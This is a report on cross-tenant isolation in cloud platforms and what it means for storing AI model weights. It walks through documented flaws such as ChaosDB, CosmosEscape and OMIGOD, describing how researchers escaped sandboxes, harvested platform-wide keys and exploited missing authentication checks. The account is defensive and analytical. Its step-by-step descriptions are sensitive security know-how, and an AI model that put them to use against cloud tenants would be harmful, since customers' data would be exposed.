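# Cross-tenant isolation flaws in cloud providers and AI hosting platforms

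## How cloud providers keep customers apart

Cloud providers such as Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud serve many customers, or tenants, from shared systems. Two tenants who are strangers may run programs on the same physical machine and store files on the same disks, but the provider promises that neither can reach the other's data. AI laboratories depend on this promise too when they keep model weights in their own cloud accounts. Weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model, and they are among a laboratory's most sensitive files because anyone who copies them can run the model.

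Cloud providers keep customers apart mostly with software. An account is a record that the provider's programs look up whenever someone asks to read a file or start a machine. AWS describes an account as the "basic security boundary" for a customer's resources. Every resource has a name that includes the owner's account number, and by default nobody in one account can use what belongs to another. None of this requires separate hardware, and Microsoft notes that directory data from several Azure customers can sit on one physical disk, separated only by the directory service's own rules.

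AWS separates customers by account, Azure by subscription and tenant, and Google Cloud by project and organization. This report uses "account boundary" for all of them. The boundary holds as long as every program that should check the record of which account owns a resource does so correctly. If one doesn't, the result can be a cross-tenant flaw, a fault on the provider's side that lets one customer read, change or run something belonging to another.

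### The layers behind an account

Every request to a cloud service must include proof of who sent it. On Azure, a token service authenticates the user, and the authorization system then checks whether that user exists, is active and has a role that permits access to the tenant. Programs need identities too. A server that loads files unattended cannot type a password, so the provider gives it a service identity with its own permissions. The server gets a temporary credential for that identity from a metadata service, an internal web address meant only for the machine itself. Anyone who can make the machine fetch that address on their behalf gets the credential.

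Amiad's *GatewayToHeaven* describes a flaw in Apigee, a Google Cloud product that passes outside requests on to a company's own servers. Apigee is a managed service, so Google runs it on machines the customer does not control. Google puts each customer's machines in a separate "tenant project". Researchers at the security company Focal Security obtained the service identity of the machines in their own tenant project from the metadata service. That alone did not expose other customers. But a data pipeline in each tenant project could read and write storage that all Apigee customers shared, and by taking over their own pipeline the researchers could reach other companies' logs and analytics.

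Customers' machines also share cables and switches, so the provider builds each customer a virtual network in software. On Azure, packet filters in the hypervisor and host operating system block all traffic for a new virtual machine by default, and the platform then adds exceptions. Azure also splits each cluster of servers into three network segments, one each for customers' machines, the controllers that manage them, and network devices and other infrastructure. Controllers can open connections to customers' machines but not the other way around, so an attacker who takes over a customer's machine should be confined to that machine's segment.

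The controllers belong to the control plane, the provider's systems that create, configure and authorise customers' resources. Separate systems carry the customers' data. Microsoft groups Azure's machines into clusters of about 1,000, each under its own "fabric controller". A control plane is hard to protect because it has to accept requests from customers. The chapter *Cross-Tenant Isolation & Provider-Side Vulnerabilities* in the online textbook *Attacking Cloud Service Providers* points out that the component enforcing a boundary is often one that tenants can send requests to. An error in how that component reads a request can therefore break the isolation between tenants.

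Cloud providers separate customers on the same server with containers or virtual machines. A container is a packaged program with its own view of files and processes, but it shares an operating-system kernel (the core that controls the hardware) with neighbouring containers. A virtual machine has its own kernel, and a hypervisor, the software that runs several virtual machines on one computer, keeps them apart. In a container escape, code breaks out of its container and gains control of the machine whose kernel it shares. In a guest-to-host escape, code inside a virtual machine gains control of the physical machine's operating system. Azure's hypervisor passes hardware requests from customers' virtual machines to a privileged virtual machine that runs the host operating system, so customers there rely on both the hypervisor and the host operating system.

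The last layer is storage, which Azure keeps on separate hardware from its computing servers. Each virtual disk has a table that maps its addresses to areas of physical disk. The table starts empty and gains entries as the customer writes data, so a new customer should never be able to read what an earlier one left behind. In September 2026, however, Cloudflare disclosed a flaw in its container service that could expose disk data from previous workloads.

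### What tenants still share

Customers cannot choose how the provider writes its permission checks, but they can often choose what kind of machine to rent.

| Arrangement | What separates tenants on a server | What tenants still share |
|---|---|---|
| Container | Features of one operating-system kernel | The kernel and its drivers, processor, memory chips, network, storage, control plane |
| MicroVM (a small virtual machine with its own kernel and few emulated devices) | A hypervisor with little device code | The hypervisor, processor, memory chips, network, storage, control plane |
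| Ordinary virtual machine | A hypervisor with more device code | The same as for a microVM |
| Dedicated host | One customer per server, with the provider's hypervisor still on it | Network, storage, control plane |
| Bare metal | One customer per server, with no provider hypervisor | Network, storage, control plane, and over time the server's own firmware |

Sources disagree about how much protection a hypervisor gives. The cloud security company Wiz, in *Improving Tenant Isolation*, considers well-hardened virtualization suitable however complex the customer-facing product is, and containers sufficient on their own only for simple products. Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt (2026), who tested neoclouds (companies whose main business is renting out GPUs) for *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security*, are stricter. They consider it bad design to have only a virtual machine between two tenants, though less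 risky than having only a container, because they think no single mistake should expose another customer. For something as valuable as a frontier model's weights, requiring more than one barrier seems safer than relying on the strength of one.

Some hypervisors are improving. In *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine*, Saidi announced a small component of AWS's hypervisor that handles all access to virtual machines' memory, processor state and devices. AWS has proved mathematically that the component protects each virtual machine's private data from unauthorised reading or change. The proof covers the calls that start, run and shut down a virtual machine, and it assumes that the hardware and the compiler work correctly. So far the component runs only on instances with Amazon's Graviton5 processor, which excludes GPU servers that use other processors.

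Even with a perfect hypervisor, tenants share the same chips, so an attacker may be able to infer a neighbour's secrets from timing, heat or other side effects. Security researchers call this a side-channel attack. Microsoft says Azure protects against all known side-channel attacks, which leaves out any not yet discovered. It also says an attacker would first have to get onto the victim's server, and that its placement algorithm makes this very hard. *Goldilocks Isolation* (2025), a paper about an isolation product from the company Edera, excludes side-channel attacks from its threat model and calls them unavoidable on shared infrastructure.

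A customer who rents a whole server still relies on some hardware that other tenants use or have used. Azure's dedicated hosts use the same network and underlying storage as its other servers. All Things Distributed's *Reinventing virtualization with the AWS Nitro System* (2020) explains that bare-metal customers get direct access to the processor and memory. AWS can offer this because it moved networking and storage functions onto separate cards that it still controls. Many neoclouds use NVIDIA's BlueField cards for a similar purpose. Nanos and colleagues describe such a card as a complete computer with its own processor, memory and operating system, and it often enforces the rules that keep tenants' networks apart. Wiping the server between customers does not wipe the card. Bare-metal tenants may also share the network that administrators use to manage the servers, and the fast network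 that links the GPUs.

Nanos and colleagues report that frontier laboratories still use bare-metal clusters and generally give the neocloud operator at most read-only access to its own systems. This trade seems sensible because the laboratory gives up the provider's hypervisor but no longer shares machines with the other tenants the hypervisor was meant to isolate.

### Where the weights sit

Suppose a laboratory stores its model's weights on AWS and runs the model there. The weights file starts in a bucket, a named container in Amazon's S3 storage service. The laboratory relies on the storage service and on the permission system that controls access to the file. Disk encryption adds limited protection, because the service decrypts the file for any request that passes the permission check. The laboratory gets more protection by encrypting the weights before uploading them, or by putting the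 key under separate permissions.

The laboratory also trusts any AWS service that it allows to access its bucket. Wiz's *Black Hat 2021* describes how researchers used one such service to read other customers' private buckets, even in accounts with no connection to the internet. The service was a confused deputy, meaning a privileged service tricked into using its own permissions for someone who lacks them.

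Next, a GPU server fetches the file using its service identity. The data passes through one of the cards mentioned above. AWS makes separate cards for virtual networks, network-attached disks and disks inside the server, and calls the whole arrangement the Nitro System. The weights then go into the server's main memory, usually in readable form. If the server is a virtual machine, the hypervisor keeps other tenants out of that memory. If it is bare metal, the laboratory relies on the provider to hand over a server with clean firmware. AWS's 2024 paper on Nitro's security design describes a dedicated security chip that guards against firmware tampering.

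The weights move from main memory to the GPU, which needs them unencrypted to do its arithmetic. NVIDIA's *Architecture Summary* lists what lies beneath a virtual machine, including the host's firmware, its virtualization software and the step that assigns a GPU to the machine. The operator also controls firmware updates, networking and storage, according to NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model*. The design NVIDIA describes is meant to let an operator run all of this without being able to read the weights. In an ordinary rental, the laboratory trusts these components, though AWSInsider (2024) quotes AWS as saying that "there is no mechanism for any Amazon employee" to access data that customers send to a GPU or other AI chip.

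A large model does not fit on one server, so the laboratory splits its weights across many servers, which exchange data over a fast internal network. On InfiniBand, a common type of network, partition keys determine which machines can communicate. Keeping customers apart therefore depends on the provider configuring those keys correctly.

All this describes one provider, but a frontier laboratory may use several. Anthropic trains and runs its Claude models on Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs and NVIDIA's GPUs (Anthropic, 2026). *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the company's stock-market prospectus names Amazon, Google and Microsoft as its main cloud suppliers and shows further deals for GPUs owned by SpaceX. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reported that Anthropic must pay Google at least $121.3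 billion, Amazon $110 billion and Microsoft about $45 billion, regardless of how much capacity it uses. Anthropic has built software that decides which jobs run on which chips across these suppliers.

A chip must hold at least part of a model's weights to run it. A laboratory that serves one model from four suppliers therefore relies on the isolation at all four, and a thief needs to defeat only one. Anthropic also sells access to Claude through the three big clouds' own AI platforms, where the model endpoint is a managed service and the account that holds the weights may not belong to Anthropic.

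### Whose fault, and how many victims

Data often leaks from clouds without any fault in the provider's systems. Providers split security work with their customers under what they call the shared-responsibility model. According to Microsoft's *Azure guidance for secure isolation*, the company's responsibility for rented virtual machines ends at the hypervisor, and the customer is responsible for everything above it, including the operating system. The provider takes on more of the work for a managed service. If a laboratory opens its storage bucket to the public or publishes its own access key, the mistake is the customer's, and the boundary between accounts has not failed.

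Some cases fall between the provider's responsibility and the customer's. The S3 problem came from AWS's own default policy, which let the service read any object in the bucket without limiting who could direct it to do so. AWS corrected the default but, as Wiz explains, could not correct policies already in place because only customers can change those. It had to alert customers and rely on them to make the change. Providers also install their own software on customers' machines, sometimes without the customer knowing, and it is then unclear who should update it.

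Flaws on the provider's side vary widely in how many customers they expose. Some let an attacker into one named victim's account, and the attacker must start again for the next victim. Others are in a component that the provider operates for everyone, such as a shared database cluster, or involve a platform-wide credential (a key, certificate or token that works for every customer of a service). *Attacking Cloud Service Providers* argues that a flaw's reach depends far more on how widely the provider shares the broken part than on how clever the bug is. For example, a missing ownership check may expose only one customer if it is in software that serves one machine, but can expose a whole region if it is in a regional control plane.

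Wiz built a framework, PEACH, for describing a tenant boundary in these terms. Wiz's *Introducing PEACH, a tenant isolation framework for cloud applications* has a reviewer ask how complex the interface open to customers is, whether customers share it or each get a copy, what type of boundary surrounds it, and how well the provider has built that boundary. The name comes from five measures for the last question:

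- **Privilege:** tenants and hosts have only the permissions they need.
- **Encryption:** each tenant's data has its own key.
- **Authentication:** each tenant proves itself to the control plane with its own validated key.
- **Connectivity:** machines cannot contact each other unless the tenants involved approve it.
- **Hygiene:** no stray secrets, software or logs lie around for an intruder to find.

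In ChaosDB, a 2021 flaw in Azure's Cosmos DB database service, Wiz found gaps in all five areas of its isolation review, even though each customer's code ran in a container inside a virtual machine. Customers can rarely do such a review themselves. Wiz complains that some vendors publish a lot about their boundaries and others very little.

Outsiders therefore learn about these boundaries mainly when one breaks, and the evidence comes in several kinds. Researchers' case reports prove that a path between customers existed at a particular provider, but seldom show whether a criminal found it first. Laboratory tests and hacking contests can show that a type of hypervisor or chip is breakable, but not that a given cloud was exposed. A survey of deployed clouds gives some idea of how common the weaknesses are, at least among the providers it tested. Intrusions show what attackers bother to do,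 and public catalogues count only the flaws that somebody chose to publish.

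## Managed databases: ChaosDB in 2021 and CosmosEscape in 2026

Azure Cosmos DB is a managed database service from Microsoft. Wiz's researchers broke through its tenant boundary in 2021 with a set of flaws they named ChaosDB, and again in 2025 with a chain they named CosmosEscape. Each attack started from an ordinary account of their own and let them obtain other customers' primary keys. Wiz's *ChaosDB explained* compares a primary key to the root password of a traditional database, because whoever holds it can read, change and delete everything in the account.

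Companies use Cosmos DB to store data for chatbots, web applications and shopping recommendations, according to Claims Journal's *Cyber Firm Wiz Says Flaw Could Have Led to Mass Exposure* (2026). An AI lab would probably not keep a large model's weights there, because the service is built for records, not very large files. But the lab would rely on many managed services with a similar structure, and few of those have had failures this well documented.

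### ChaosDB

In 2019 Microsoft added Jupyter Notebook to Cosmos DB. Jupyter is an open-source tool for writing code in a web page and seeing the results beside it, and customers used it to explore and chart their data. According to Wiz's *ChaosDB*, Microsoft turned the feature on for all Cosmos DB databases in February 2021. It was on by default in new accounts and turned off automatically after three days if the owner hadn't used it. Many customers therefore had a notebook for a few days without knowing it.

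Notebooks let customers run any code on Microsoft's machines, so Microsoft put the notebooks in containers. On August 9, 2021, Nir Ohfeld and Sagi Tzadik of Wiz set up a notebook on their own account and looked for a way to escape its container.

The researchers first became root (the administrator with full privileges) inside the container. The notebook accepted several programming languages and ran each one through a separate background process. Python code ran as a restricted user, but for reasons they never learned, the C# process ran as root, so any C# code did too.

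A container can still confine an intruder who has root access inside it. But the firewall rules that stopped the notebook from contacting three internal destinations were set within the container, where root could delete them. Ohfeld and Tzadik, who did delete them, suggest enforcing such rules outside the container, where root cannot change them.

One of the blocked destinations was the metadata service, which also holds a description of the machine. The researchers were running Linux commands, but the description was of a Windows machine in a subscription they did not own. They concluded that this machine was their container's host and that it belonged to some kind of shared environment.

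Another was WireServer, an internal service that supplies every Azure virtual machine with settings and certificates for the management software Microsoft installs on it. WireServer encrypts the certificates with a public key that the requester supplies, but it did not check whose key that was, so the researchers supplied their own. The reply came in an undocumented format, which they decoded by reverse-engineering Microsoft's Windows software. They expected one certificate and its private key but got 25. The 25 certificates share only nine different names, so some were probably older and newer versions of the same certificate, but several gave access to systems far beyond the researchers' own notebook.

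One certificate gave Ohfeld and Tzadik access to the management system for the cluster that ran the notebook. Cosmos DB uses Service Fabric, a Microsoft product for running many programs across a cluster of machines. The researchers listed the programs running on it and saw more than 500 Cosmos DB instances, including other customers'. Each entry contained the account's primary key, an access token for its notebook and a key to the notebook's saved files, all encrypted. Another of the 25 certificates decrypted them. With the decrypted keys and tokens, the researchers could have changed other customers' databases or run code in their notebooks.

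The access also extended beyond that cluster, whose settings led to storage accounts with hundreds of gigabytes of operational logs. Some of the logs mentioned management systems that were open to the internet, and the researchers found more than 100 such systems when they scanned Microsoft's network. The certificate they had used on their own cluster had the name of a region in the western United States, but it also worked on clusters in other regions.

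This last finding seems to me the most serious in the chain. An attacker who had copied the certificate could have left the notebook and continued from another computer, so to shut them out Microsoft had to revoke the certificates as well as switch off notebooks. Wiz reported the flaws on August 12, saw that the notebook feature was off by August 14, and noticed on August 16 that some of the credentials it had obtained had stopped working.

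### Why customers had to change their own keys

Microsoft could close the notebook route on its own, but anyone who had already copied a primary key could keep using that key. Menn (2021), in *Exclusive-Microsoft warns thousands of cloud customers of exposed databases*, reported that Microsoft could not change those keys itself and so emailed customers on August 26 asking them to create new ones.

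Regenerating a Cosmos DB key cuts off every program that still uses the old one. The key is a bearer token, which means that the service accepts it from anyone who presents it. A customer may have copied it into a website, a monthly billing job and several other programs, and Microsoft has no list of these. Microsoft gives each account a secondary key so that the customer can move its programs to that key and then regenerate the primary one without interruption, but this works only if the customer has found every program. Microsoft's Cosmos DB team describes replacing a leaked key as "painful, error-prone, and often incomplete."

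Wiz said Microsoft notified over 30% of Cosmos DB customers. Microsoft had confirmed to Wiz that the flaw affected several thousand customers, and Dissent (2021), in *Microsoft Cloud Databases Vulnerable for Years, Firm Says*, relayed a Bloomberg report that put the number at more than 3,300. Microsoft declined to say how many companies it had notified, according to CyberScoop's *Microsoft Azure vulnerability exposed thousands of cloud databases*.

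Wiz objected to Microsoft's decision to notify only customers whose keys were visible during the week or so of Wiz's research. Wiz said the flaw had been exploitable for months and possibly years, and that an earlier attacker could have taken keys from a different set of accounts, including new ones whose owners never opened a notebook. Wiz thought most Cosmos DB customers had probably been at risk.

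Wiz had the better argument on this point, because Microsoft's list identified the customers whose keys Wiz could have taken, which is a poor guide to whose keys a criminal might have taken the previous spring. Government agencies also gave broader advice than Microsoft's emails did. TechRadar's *CISA urges all Microsoft Cosmos DB users to update passwords now* reported that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency had urged Cosmos DB customers in general to replace their keys. CERT-EU's *Security Advisory 2021-045* (2021) also advised customers to review past activity on their accounts, and noted that some could turn keys off altogether and have programs prove their identity through Azure's directory service instead.

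Microsoft reported in *Update on the vulnerability in the Azure Cosmos DB Jupyter Notebook Feature* (2021) that neither third parties nor security researchers had accessed customer data because of the flaw. Wiz, however, claimed "complete unrestricted access" to thousands of customers' databases. The two accounts can both be true if Wiz collected keys without using them to open those databases, and Microsoft did acknowledge in its email to customers that the researchers had had access to keys.

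Microsoft's 2021 email also told customers that accounts behind a firewall or a virtual network had extra protection. Wiz agreed that an attacker could steal the key to such an account but could not then read the data from the internet.

### The notebook flaw of 2022

By 2022 Cosmos DB had notebooks again, as a preview feature. The service now kept each one in a temporary workspace, which it deleted within an hour. Because of a change made on August 12, 2022, a program behind the feature stopped authenticating requests properly. Orca Security found the problem, named it CosMiss and reported it on October 4. Microsoft fixed it worldwide within two days.

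While the flaw lasted, anyone who knew the identifier of another customer's open workspace could read and change the notebooks in it. Microsoft argued that nobody could realistically find one, because each identifier was a random 128-bit number, with about 3.4 × 10^38 possible values. If a million workspaces were open at once and an attacker tried a billion identifiers every second for an hour, those 3.6 × 10^12 guesses would have about a 1 in 10^20 chance of finding even one workspace. The real odds were even lower, since by Microsoft's count 99.8% of Cosmos DB customers didn't use notebooks.

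The arithmetic makes guessing an identifier impractical, but an attacker might learn one some other way, such as from a log file or a screenshot. With authentication broken, the identifier had become the only secret protecting the workspace, and people may be less careful with an identifier than with a password. Microsoft searched its logs from August 12 to October 6 for signs of mass guessing and found none. The search is weaker evidence against an attack by someone who already had the identifier, because they would not have needed to guess.

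Sources also differ on what the intruder could have done next. *Alert! Critical Vulnerability in Microsoft Azure Cosmos DB* (Chickowski, 2022) described a critical flaw that allowed remote code execution, which would let an outsider run programs on the victim's system. Microsoft maintained that an intruder could not use the flaw to run notebooks or reach the data in the Cosmos DB account. If Microsoft is right, the worst outcome was an hour's access to one customer's notebooks. Authentication had failed, but the damage stayed small because each workspace was separate, short-lived and hard to find.

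### CosmosEscape

Cosmos DB accepts queries in several languages, including Gremlin, which suits questions about connections in data, such as finding the friends of every user over 30. In *CosmosEscape*, Avrahami and Maman (2026) report noticing an error message from .NET, Microsoft's programming platform, while running Gremlin queries with help from an early version of Wiz's AI vulnerability researcher. Most open-source Gremlin software runs on Java, so the message suggested that Microsoft had written its own Gremlin engine.

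Gremlin was a promising target because its servers often turn a query into a small program and run it. A database that receives a query in SQL, the most common query language, instead matches it to a fixed set of built-in operations. With Gremlin, the customer is in effect running code on the provider's server, and safety depends on a sandbox, a set of restrictions on what that code may do. Avrahami and Maman knew that such sandboxes had a poor record.

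Microsoft's engine translated each query into .NET code and was meant to confine it to Gremlin operations. The restrictions did not adequately account for reflection, a .NET feature that lets a running program look up other code and call it. Reflection makes it hard for any sandbox to screen out forbidden operations, because a query can find one while it runs without openly naming it beforehand. By sending queries to their own database, the researchers were able to read files on the server, then write files, and finally run any program. They demonstrated this by having the server return its own name.

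Avrahami and Maman had reached the DB Gateway, the service that receives and runs customers' queries, on clusters shared by many tenants. The customers' databases were elsewhere, and the gateway connected to them with the account's primary key, as any other program would. So they asked how the gateway obtained their own account's key.

It used a signing key, which it could obtain with credentials available on the cluster. A request signed with that key would return an account's primary key. The researchers then found that the key worked for every tenant, in every region and for all the query languages, through addresses that anyone on the internet could reach. They called the signing key the Cosmos Master Key.

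An attacker would still have needed to know which accounts existed. The Config Store, a directory in each region, listed every Cosmos DB account along with its owner's subscription and tenant identifiers, its network settings and other details. The Config Store was itself a Cosmos DB database, so an attacker could have used the master key to get its primary key too, then looked up a particular company, found its databases and taken their keys.

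Avrahami and Maman note that Microsoft Teams, Microsoft Copilot and Entra ID also store data in Cosmos DB, and that their databases were potentially accessible. Entra ID authenticates Azure's users, so an attacker who could have altered the right records there might have gained access to other services, perhaps including the storage where a laboratory keeps its model weights. Wiz does not claim to have tried this, and Entra ID may have had other protections.

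### Why private databases were open too

Many customers configure Cosmos DB to accept connections only from certain addresses or from their own private network. As Microsoft told customers in 2021, this restriction offered protection against someone with a stolen primary key.

Network isolation offered no protection against someone who controlled the DB Gateway, because the gateway enforced it. The gateway looked up the permitted addresses in the Config Store and rejected requests from anywhere else. An intruder running code on the gateway was already past that check and could connect to private databases directly. The researchers also had write access to the Config Store, which suggested to them that an attacker might have been able to overwrite a customer's network settings.

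A customer's secret key and closed network both depended on the same gateway. The settings page did not show this, so the customer would reasonably have counted them as two separate barriers around its data.

### The two-day fix and the eight-month fix

Wiz reported CosmosEscape on November 20, 2025. Microsoft acknowledged it the same day and blocked the Gremlin route with a hot fix within 48 hours. InfoQ's *Wiz Discloses CosmosEscape, and Practitioners Debate What Customers Could Have Done* (2026) reports that Microsoft did not eliminate the master key until July 2026, when it finished introducing a new credential system in all regions. InfoQ says this work took six months, but the dates it gives are about eight months apart. Wiz published its account on July 30.

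Some readers thought this was far too slow. InfoQ quotes others who defended Microsoft, including a commenter who explained that the gateway had used the master key to fetch each account's key before passing on a request. Removing the master key meant rebuilding how the service authenticated to its own databases while customers and Microsoft's other products kept using them. That is a fair defence of the delay, but until the new system reached a given region, any other bug that let a customer run code on the gateway could presumably have exposed the same key. Keeping the flaw secret during those months was probably the right decision.

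Microsoft said it had "fully addressed" the problem and found "no evidence of customer impact based on our investigations." It did not say how many customers the flaw could have affected. Both companies told customers they did not need to do anything.

This advice differs from that of 2021, when Microsoft asked thousands of customers to replace their keys as a precaution. A CosmosEscape attacker could also have collected primary keys, and retiring the master key would not by itself invalidate them. The advice therefore depends on Microsoft being right that nobody took any. InfoQ points out that neither company has said what period the log review covered. A customer with very sensitive data might reasonably have replaced its keys anyway.

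### Customer code next to a key that opens everything

| | ChaosDB | CosMiss | CosmosEscape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported | August 2021 | October 2022 | November 2025 |
| Way in | Notebook code that ran as root | Notebook requests that skipped authentication | A query that escaped its sandbox |
| What the intruder could reach | Certificates that opened management clusters and decrypted customers' keys | One workspace at a time, given its identifier | A signing key that could fetch any account's primary key |
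| Time to close the way in | 2 days | 2 days | 2 days |
| What Microsoft asked of customers | Replace their keys | Nothing | Nothing |

Wiz got in through two largely unrelated bugs, a background process with too many privileges and a gap in a query language's sandbox. But in both ChaosDB and CosmosEscape, Microsoft ran customers' code where it could reach a platform-wide credential once it escaped its restrictions.

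I think the placement of the credential was a worse mistake than the bug that exposed it in both cases. If WireServer had given the notebook's host only the certificates for that customer's notebook, Ohfeld and Tzadik would still have become root and deleted the firewall rules, but they would have reached only their own database, which they could already access. Likewise, a flaw in the Gremlin sandbox is a much smaller problem if the machine outside the sandbox can open only the account that sent the query. Software that runs strangers' code will occasionally have bugs that let a program escape, and designers can more easily limit what that program can access than prevent every escape.

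A shared gateway needs some way to reach every customer's database, but it doesn't need a single key that works for all of them. It could instead receive a short-lived credential with each request, valid only for that account. An intruder could still abuse the accounts whose requests passed through during the break-in, which would be serious, but could not pick any company from a directory or steal a key that worked everywhere. Another option is to run each customer's queries in a separate microVM that holds no shared secrets. Either design costs more to build and run than a single key, which may be why the gateway used one.

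ChaosDB had already shown this danger in Cosmos DB. Neither company has said when the signing key came into use, so it is unclear whether Microsoft knew about it in 2021 and left it there. But whatever review followed ChaosDB, Cosmos DB still had a credential of this kind four years later. *Azure's Weakest Link* (Gulbrandsrud, 2026) describes a similar problem in another Azure service, where a shared gateway could be tricked into using other customers' stored credentials.

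Customers could do little about these flaws except encrypt their data before it reached the database. InfoQ suggests that they ask the provider of any shared service where it keeps a credential that spans tenants, and what it would take to remove it. These are good questions, but I doubt many customers are important enough to get full answers, though a frontier laboratory that spends billions of dollars with a provider might be.

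### What a security vendor's report can prove

Wiz sells cloud security products and benefits from publicity about dramatic discoveries. The company gave ChaosDB a logo and a website. By the time of CosmosEscape, Wiz belonged to Alphabet, whose Google Cloud competes with Azure. Wiz's descriptions of the flaws may therefore be exaggerated, but its central claims have good support.

There is little doubt that the flaws existed, because Microsoft confirmed both even though it had reason to deny them. It paid Wiz $40,000 for reporting ChaosDB and spent eight months replacing the credentials involved in CosmosEscape. Claims Journal quotes two outside researchers who also took CosmosEscape seriously. Karl Fosaaen of the security company NetSPI said that sensitive data often ends up in Cosmos DB, though he cautioned that similar discoveries come up periodically across cloud services. Vaisha Bernard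 of Eye Security thought a hacker who had found the flaw first could have done "some pretty serious damage."

The reach of each flaw is a little less certain. For ChaosDB, Wiz published the list of certificates and described clusters it had opened in several regions, and Microsoft supplied its own figure of several thousand customers. For CosmosEscape, the claim that every database was open depends on Wiz's account of how the signing key behaved. I find it believable, partly because the gateway needed something like that key to do its job. But outsiders cannot repeat the test, as they usually could with an old version of software that people install themselves, because Cosmos DB runs only on Microsoft's machines and the vulnerable version is gone once Microsoft has fixed it. Wiz scheduled a conference talk on the full chain for August 6, 2026, which would let experts judge the method.

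It is much harder to establish whether criminals exploited the flaws before researchers found them. On *ChaosDB*, its website for the 2021 flaw, Wiz answered that question with "We don't know." Researchers see only their own activity, and the provider has the logs. Even the logs may not be enough, because Microsoft's Cosmos DB team acknowledges that logs of a shared key don't reliably identify who used it. A thief with a stolen key could look much like the customer. With CosmosEscape, the gateway also fetched primary keys routinely, so a few extra requests might not have stood out. Microsoft's finding of no customer impact is some reassurance, since a careless attacker would probably have left traces, but it should be less reassuring about a patient one.

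These reports are also hard to generalise to other services, because researchers seldom publish their failed attempts. Wiz's success against Cosmos DB in 2021 and again in 2025 may mean that this service was weaker than most. It may also mean that Wiz's researchers knew the service well and kept looking at it, in which case other managed databases could have similar keys that nobody outside their providers has found.

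## Flaws in provider agents, identities and permission checks

Both of Wiz's attacks on Cosmos DB began with an escape, from a container in 2021 and from a query language's sandbox in 2025. Attackers can exploit many other flaws without an escape. They send an ordinary request to a program, which grants it because its developers left out a check or applied it to the wrong thing. The missing check may concern the sender's password, a disk's owner or a user's tenant.

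### OMIGOD: a provider's agent inside the customer's machine

Cloud providers install small background programs, or agents, on customers' virtual machines to collect logs and apply settings. One of Azure's agents was Open Management Infrastructure (OMI), an open-source program sponsored by Microsoft. When customers with Linux machines turned on services such as Azure Log Analytics or Azure Automation, Azure installed OMI on those machines and ran it as root. Wiz complained in *"Secret" Agent Exposes Azure Customers To Unauthorized Code Execution* (2021) that customers had agreed only to log collection, and that Azure had almost no public documentation on OMI.

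In June 2021 Wiz reported four flaws in OMI, which it later named OMIGOD. The worst had a severity score of 9.8 out of 10. OMI could accept commands over a network, with the sender's name and password in the request's authorization header. Wiz's *OMIGOD* explains that OMI rejected wrong passwords but checked them only when the header was present, so a request without one went straight to the code that runs commands. That code identified the sender from a record that OMI had filled with zeros when the connection opened, and on Linux user number zero is root. Anyone who could reach OMI's network port could run any command with full privileges by leaving out the header.

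The other three flaws let someone with a restricted account on the machine become root. In at least one of them, a front-end process passed some messages to OMI's privileged process without first making the sender log in, and the user's record again contained zeros. According to Wiz, a minimal fix for the remote flaw was to initialize the record with an invalid user number, so that skipping the password check would no longer make the sender root.

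OMIGOD was a flaw in provider software running on the customer's machine, and it did not break the isolation between accounts. An attacker needed a network path to the machine but not an Azure account. *Attacking Cloud Service Providers* makes the same distinction, but still ranks OMIGOD among the most severe cases it covers because Microsoft had put the agent on so many customers' machines. The distinction may have mattered little to customers who had never heard of OMI.

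### How many machines were exposed

Wiz analysed a small sample of Azure tenants and found over 65% at risk. It estimated that the flaws affected thousands of customers and millions of machines. However, these numbers cover all four flaws, and Wiz said most Azure services using OMI did not open its network port. With the port closed, an attacker first needed some access to the machine.

Microsoft's *Additional Guidance Regarding OMI Vulnerabilities within Azure VM Management Extensions* (2021) reports that the remotely exploitable flaw affected only customers who used one of a few tools for managing Linux machines remotely. For most of the affected services, including Log Analytics and Azure Security Center, it lists only the risk of a local user becoming root.

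Internet scans found very few machines open to the remote attack. Censys, an internet scanning company, expected thousands. Its *Understanding the impact of OMIGOD (CVE-2021-38647)* (2021) reports 2.3 million machines with something running on the ports OMI uses, but other software uses those ports too. When Censys checked for OMI itself, it found 56 machines that were probably vulnerable, then 101 with a better test. DIVD (2021), a Dutch group that scans for vulnerable systems, also found little exposure to the internet. It still considered OMIGOD a significant risk because an intruder on one machine could use it to take over others on the same private network, which internet scans can't reach.

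The two figures are compatible because 65% is the share of tenants with vulnerable software, while 101 is the number of machines that anyone on the internet could probably have taken over. The 101 better indicates how many customers a stranger could have attacked directly. Neither figure shows how many machines were open to an intruder already inside a company's network.

### The attacks that followed

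Wiz and Microsoft disclosed the flaws on September 14, 2021. The Record's *DDoS botnets, cryptominers target Azure systems after OMIGOD exploit goes public* (2021) says attacks began on the night of September 16, hours after a security company published working attack code. About 10 servers were scanning for victims that night, and more than 100 by the next morning. The attackers installed software that mined cryptocurrency or added the machine to a botnet, a network of hijacked computers used to flood websites with traffic. Burt's *Attackers Exploit OMIGOD Flaw in Azure Despite Microsoft Fixes* (2021) says the Mirai botnet then closed OMI's port to keep rivals out.

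More damaging attacks followed these crude ones. EIP's *CVE-2021-38647* notes that criminals have used the remote flaw in ransomware campaigns, and that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) added it to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities in November 2021. OMIGOD is the only flaw in this section with public evidence of criminal exploitation.

Microsoft's handling of the fix gave attackers more time. It put the corrected code in OMI's public repository on August 12 but did not release a patched version until September 8. Anyone who compared the old and new code during those four weeks could have found the flaws. Microsoft's first instructions to customers also failed, because Azure's Linux machines were not set up to download from the source that had the patched version. On September 15, Azure was still installing the vulnerable version on new machines.

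At first, updating was largely up to customers. CISA's *Microsoft Releases Security Update for Azure Linux Open Management Infrastructure* (2021) repeated Microsoft's instruction that they "must update vulnerable extensions". Microsoft then began updating many of the Azure machines itself and finished by September 30, though customers who had installed OMI on their own still had to update it. Wiz asked who should be responsible for patching an agent that the customer doesn't know exists. The provider is the sensible choice, since it chose to install the agent and knows which services use it.

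Microsoft's management software has had similar problems since. Cymulate (2026) found that Windows Admin Center did not check login tokens properly, so an attacker with administrator rights on one machine could run code on others in the same tenant. Microsoft released a fix in January 2026. As with OMIGOD, the flaw did not let attackers get from one account into another.

### AttachMe: a missing check on who owns a disk

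In June 2022, Wiz's engineers were connecting their product to Oracle's cloud when they noticed that they could attach almost any disk to a virtual machine without permission. They tried it with a disk in another customer's account, and that worked too. Wiz named the flaw AttachMe.

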